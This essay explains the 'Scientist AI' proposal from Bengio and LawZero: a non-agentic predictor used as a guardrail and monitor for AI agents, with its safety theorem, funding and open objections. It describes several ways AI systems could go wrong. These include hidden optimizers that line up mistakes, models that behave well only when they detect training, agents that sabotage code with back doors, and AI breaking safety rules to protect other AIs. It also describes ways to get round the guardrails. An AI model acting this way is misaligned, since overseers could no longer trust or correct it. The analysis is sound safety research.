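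When Bengio and his colleagues published the design, researchers had tried these methods only on theories in particular fields that were short enough for a network much smaller than the leading models to generate. Bengio's group therefore has two plans and wants to pursue both at once, because it doesn't know how soon dangerous agents will arrive.

In the short term, Bengio and his colleagues would adapt an existing language model to work as a guardrail. They would train it to propose short explanations and to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of how likely someone is to phrase it that way. In the long term, they would train a Scientist AI from scratch, so that it never learns to imitate people. The short-term version could be ready much sooner, but it starts from a model trained in the way they consider dangerous, so the strongest arguments for the Scientist AI don't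 apply to it.

### What it would be for

One use is scientific research. The system would propose theories and suggest experiments that are likely to tell them apart. In the example above, it would look for a test for which the two theories predict different results. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical suggestions, and people would run the experiment and add the result to the data.

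The Scientist AI could also check what AI agents do. It would consider the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) treats such a predictor as one component of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. LawZero's research director, Iulian Serban, goes further and calls the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems." The 2025 paper said only that it would be a valuable line of defense, and that more research was needed on agents that hide their goals.

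The remaining use is to help people find out whether they can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so, how. An untrusted agent doing this work could sabotage it by writing code with a hidden back door. Bengio and colleagues think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, so they don't intend the Scientist AI to replace agents forever.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

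The authors concede that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by using a program like Auto-GPT that repeatedly asks it what someone with a certain goal would do next and carries out the answers. They also accept that asking for plans could bring back instrumental goals without any reward, because a plan that is likely to succeed may involve the same dangerous steps. *Tools want to become agents*, an older essay, gives an example. If someone asks a very capable AI for the best plan, the AI is one of the most powerful resources available, so the best plan may be to let it act.

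In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond by putting any agency into a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model, and having the Predictor check what the scaffold does. This is an improvement because people can read a program to see what goal it pursues, which they can't do with the billions of numbers in a neural network. But Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor from their formal argument, and someone who wants an unguarded agent can delete the check.

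A system that isn't an agent can still be misused. A person could ask it to help design a biological weapon or election propaganda. Under the 2025 proposal, a second copy of the Scientist AI would estimate whether an answer would do harm and withhold it if so. Fornasiere and colleagues would also limit public users to factual questions and forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

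The ban on questions about agents would block the simplest way to build one, but also many useful questions, such as how drivers would respond to a new toll. A programmer could get around the ban by listing possible actions and asking how likely each is to produce a certain result. Those can be factual questions, so only the check for harm could block them. Someone who had stolen a copy of the model could ignore all these limits.

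### Whether the guard can keep up

Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a cleverer agent might get around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the objection that if the trustworthy system is just as capable and costs about as much to run, there is no reason to use the untrusted one.

One possible reply is that checking work is easier than doing it. Fornasiere and colleagues point to results in computer science in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. If this also held for AI agents, the guard could be weaker than the agent it checks. But a mathematical proof follows fixed rules, whereas judging whether a plan is harmful can require as much knowledge of the world as making the plan.

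The better reply is that companies are building agents anyway, and a guardrail would make them safer. In 2025, Bengio and his coauthors partly accepted the objection for the most powerful agents. They suggested that stronger guarantees might require starting with a Scientist AI, turning it into an agent, and keeping its guardrails.

### Whether anyone would choose it

The debate about whether safe tools can compete with agents is older than Bengio's proposal. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to you. He called this "tool" AI. Gwern answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools in two ways.

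The first advantage of agents is economic. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, so firms that remove the supervisor will outcompete those that keep one. The second advantage is intelligence, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to try next. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should never do worse than a tool.

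Bengio's design addresses part of this. The Scientist AI would also choose informative experiments, without needing a reward for changing the world. Gwern's last point is only about ability, and a customer who also has to pay for accidents might reasonably prefer the tool. The argument about speed is strong against a system that waits for human approval, but much weaker against an automatic guardrail, which could check actions far faster than a person.

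Still, many people want software that does the job for them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI may not need to be an agent to outperform humans, but predicts that the most influential systems will be autonomous because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that companies are working on agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

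Bengio's main answer to competition is political. In a 2023 post, he suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone proves them safe, and cited nuclear power and human cloning as precedents for international agreement. He also wondered whether the current world order could manage this. The 2025 paper argues that technical solutions alone can't prevent people from misusing the system or turning it into an agent, and that laws and treaties are also necessary. Bengio and his co-authors hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if there is a safer way to get most of the benefits.

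Cloning is an encouraging precedent but not a close one, because nobody stood to make trillions of dollars from cloning people. Bengio presents the design as one bet among several, saying in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), "The stakes are so high, we should try multiple approaches."

The guardrail depends less on politics than the ban does. A company might buy a guardrail that is cheap and doesn't block too much useful work, because its customers don't want agents that delete their files or attack other companies. But keeping everyone from building unguarded agents would still require governments willing to enforce a ban.

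## LawZero and its case that the predictor would be safe

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. The organization grew out of Mila, and its name refers to a law in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbids robots from harming humanity. Bengio made it a nonprofit to protect its research from commercial and political pressure. The Decoder reported that he told the Financial Times he doubted companies like OpenAI would stay true to their original missions.

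LawZero started with about $30 million from donors such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. It had 15 employees, and Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By August it had raised more than US$35 million and won a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size, Hemmadi reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).

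Governments then offered far more. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to back LawZero, which wanted to grow to over 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to CAD 300 million (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) omits the "up to", but LawZero may receive less. The money is for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing center in Canada. It frees LawZero from having to sell anything, but makes it depend on governments, whose pressure Bengio had wanted to avoid.

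LawZero's main papers on the Scientist AI describe a design and argue that it would be safe, but they don't report tests of a trained system. When Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, LawZero (2026) said the resources would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, which implies that much of that work was still to come.

LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models, summarized on its *Research* page. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network. A model that recognizes dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave well only then. The experiment used versions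 of Llama, Olmo and Qwen, so it didn't test the Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues make the most detailed case for the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). They argue that successful training would produce an honest Predictor, and that even imperfect training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous one. They call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and its starting assumptions, and not on the effects of those answers, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

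### Separating facts from claims

The Flat Earth Society's FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². A language model trained on that page learns to write similar sentences. The Predictor would instead learn from the statement that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting epistemic contextualization. A training record counts as a factual observation only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a "communication act," a record of who said something, where and when. For example, "Hello!" becomes the fact that a particular person said "Hello!"

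This is a problem because most of the data would then be about what people say, while users want to know what is true. The Explainer helps solve it by proposing statements that might account for the data. Whenever someone makes a claim, these statements must include the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose a hundred unrelated laboratories report that a compound lowers blood pressure. If it does, that one fact explains all hundred reports. Otherwise, each report may need its own explanation, and the system favors short explanations.

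The argument is weaker when sources aren't independent. If a hundred websites copied a press release, the press release explains them all, and the compound might do nothing. Recording each source and date should help the Predictor notice the copying, but would help less with a misconception that nearly everyone shares. Bengio and his co-authors assume this step works, and say developers need to test that assumption. They suggest asking the same question in different wordings and languages, and comparing what the Predictor rates as true with what it expects people to say.

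### Predicting a lie without telling one

Suppose a con artist is selling a worthless investment. An honest Predictor assigns a 95% probability to the con artist telling customers that their money is safe, and a 2% probability to the money actually being safe. Neither estimate is a lie, although the first predicts one. A language model asked to continue the con artist's email would write the lie itself.

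The same distinction applies to goals. The Predictor is supposed to treat a statement like "I don't want to be shut down" as evidence about the speaker, not as behavior to imitate. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain some of the stranger misbehavior of current AI systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems, which does nothing for the user's goal.

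However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could recover an ordinary language model's predictions by asking the Predictor how likely a text is to continue with each possible next word. They mention this to show that contextualization doesn't discard information, but it also means that anyone free to ask such questions could use the Predictor to write the con artist's email, one word at a time.

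For harder questions, the Predictor can use the Explainer at run time too. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might sketch a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each step and uses those estimates to reach its answer. It can also average over several sketches. People can then read the steps behind the answer instead of seeing only a single number.

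### Training without a stake in the outcome

An AI whose forecasts move markets could cause the recession it predicted. Developers would encourage this if they released several versions of the AI and kept the one whose forecasts proved most accurate, because some versions might score well by influencing events.

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive. Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of records, and they could never reward it or choose between versions based on the effects of its released answers. The Predictor would still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers could add records of events after its release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

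Following this rule would take discipline, because companies normally improve a product by releasing it and changing it in response to customers' reactions. If LawZero discarded a version of the Predictor because users disliked its effects, LawZero would be selecting for consequences, even if the training code included nothing about them.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They consider swapping possible futures that share the same past and that the Predictor's starting assumptions treat as equally likely, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. A training process is consequence-invariant if such swaps don't change how it updates the Predictor.

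Their example is a number that starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. Up and down are symmetric, so a fully consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, since any pull toward +5 has to come with an equal pull toward −5. But it could steer the number toward zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

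The authors acknowledge this gap, and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they don't analyze. This is a serious limitation, because a future in which people can switch an AI off is not obviously the mirror image of one in which they can't. The mathematical version may therefore offer little protection against the outcome Bengio worries about most. The plain rule against rewarding consequences probably provides more protection. The authors are still studying how the two versions relate.

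### Deciding which answers to release

An honest answer can still do harm, so ordinary program code would check each answer before releasing it. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer, and again if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer when:

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

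The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose α is 1. If an answer would raise the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so the system withholds the answer. But if the risk is already 50%, the system could release an answer that raises it to 73%, because the log-odds rise by slightly less than 1. Designers would need a much smaller α for harms that are already likely.

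The check also relies on the assumption that giving no answer is the safe choice. That is usually reasonable, but a doctor in an emergency may need an answer, and according to the paper, such cases require a separate analysis.

A more basic weakness is that the check relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so if the Predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail effectively stops working.

### The safety bound

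The paper's main theorem is about that failure. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds come from the ideal Bayesian posterior, not from the Predictor's own estimates. The limit applies to the total increase over the whole period of use, because many small increases can add up.

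The authors sort all possible Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They then show that, at any point in training:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share at any level. After training, the dangerous share at each level is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is an average across the levels, so it has the same upper bound.

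Suppose that at most one in a billion untrained Predictors is dangerous at any level, and that training multiplies this share by at most a thousand. Then the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 100%, which tells us nothing. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but the bound is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. The authors argue that it is, but they haven't measured either number.

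They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 healthy users. If each user has 100 critical exchanges with the chatbot, the Predictor has to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000.

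The authors say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, however, the number could be far larger. A single false belief, such as that agreeing with a distressed user is always harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the Predictors at some level of loss had that belief, R_shell would be at least 1%, and the bound would be useless once C_bad reached 100.

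Training might correct such a belief, because the authors require it to include plenty of questions about safety. The simple bound gives no credit for this, since it uses the worst share at any level. A sharper version in the appendix treats each level separately. It says that the dangerous share at a given level is at most:

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

K measures how much the information that guides training happens to reveal about which Predictors are dangerous. K_μ measures how much the random starting point favors them. N is the number of different patterns of mistakes that could cause the harm, and dΨ measures how rare each pattern is. If the first three terms add up to 50 and dΨ is 100, the share is at most about 2 × 10^−22. If they add up to 100 and dΨ is 50, the bound is useless. The authors expect dΨ to be by far the largest term, because there are vastly more questions the Predictor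 could get wrong than questions that matter for a particular harm. They warn that dΨ could be much smaller if the harmful mistakes barely affected the loss.

They argue that C_bad is small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training would find dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents might not be rare. Training rewards accuracy, so if networks that pursue goals turned out to be unusually good at prediction, training would favor them even though it doesn't reward their goals.

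Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss. The authors recommend looking for them, but note that finding none wouldn't prove the claim. The search would also be hard at the levels of loss that matter, because R_shell describes networks before training, and almost no untrained network predicts well.

### Hidden goals and other objections

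In the paper, Bengio and colleagues answer several objections to the design. One is that a network trained only to predict might still develop a hidden optimizer, an internal process that pursues a goal of its own. They reply that such an optimizer could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Those errors would raise the loss, and Predictors that make them should be rare.

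This reply is weakest against the possibility of a hidden optimizer. It is very unlikely that 10,000 separate mistakes would line up by chance, but a hidden optimizer would line them up on purpose. Counting possible mistakes doesn't tell us how often training produces such an optimizer. An optimizer that could tell training from real use might also answer the safety questions correctly during training. LawZero's experiment doesn't show that a Predictor could do this, but it is a reason to check.

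A different objection is that some predictions make themselves true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm. If the Predictor announces 5%, they stay calm. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate once people hear them. Bengio and his co-authors would have the Predictor work out the effect of announcing each number. The surrounding code would then choose which one to announce, and could select the forecast that does less harm. Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people hear it, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there. The code would then release the forecast that comes closest to being accurate.

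This keeps the choice visible. But the system then selects which future to encourage, and whoever writes the code has real power over the bank.

The remaining worry is that the Predictor could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so its stated reasons would omit something important. The design makes this harder, since the Explainer's statements have to improve the predictions and the training penalizes contradictions between them. The authors admit that this solves only part of the problem, but argue that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution because unspoken beliefs become dangerous only through coordinated mistakes. As with the hidden optimizer, the conclusion then depends on the two unmeasured numbers.

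### What the argument leaves out

Besides misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues leave out what happens when several Predictors interact. Such interactions matter for any plan to use one copy to check another, because copies trained on the same data would probably share many blind spots. They also exclude attacks by people who ask the system misleading questions, and harm from honest mistakes, such as missing a danger that the data don't reveal.

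Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. The authors say that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think their design can manage with an imperfect definition, because training never pushes the Predictor to look for loopholes in it. That is an advantage over giving an agent the same definition as a goal, at least until someone connects the Predictor to an agent that does look for loopholes.

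The most practical gap is contextualization, which would require a program to go through an enormous amount of text and work out who is claiming what. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. An existing language model would be the obvious tool, but its mistakes would end up in the Predictor's training data, and an attacker who corrupted the model could corrupt the Predictor too.

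Because LawZero plans to train the Predictor from scratch, it can't save money by starting with someone else's language model. To compete with the best language models, it would probably need about as much computing power as they do, and it would also have to pay for rewriting the data and training the Explainer. LawZero also suggests experiments that start from an existing model, which would be much cheaper and could show whether the new training makes a model more honest.
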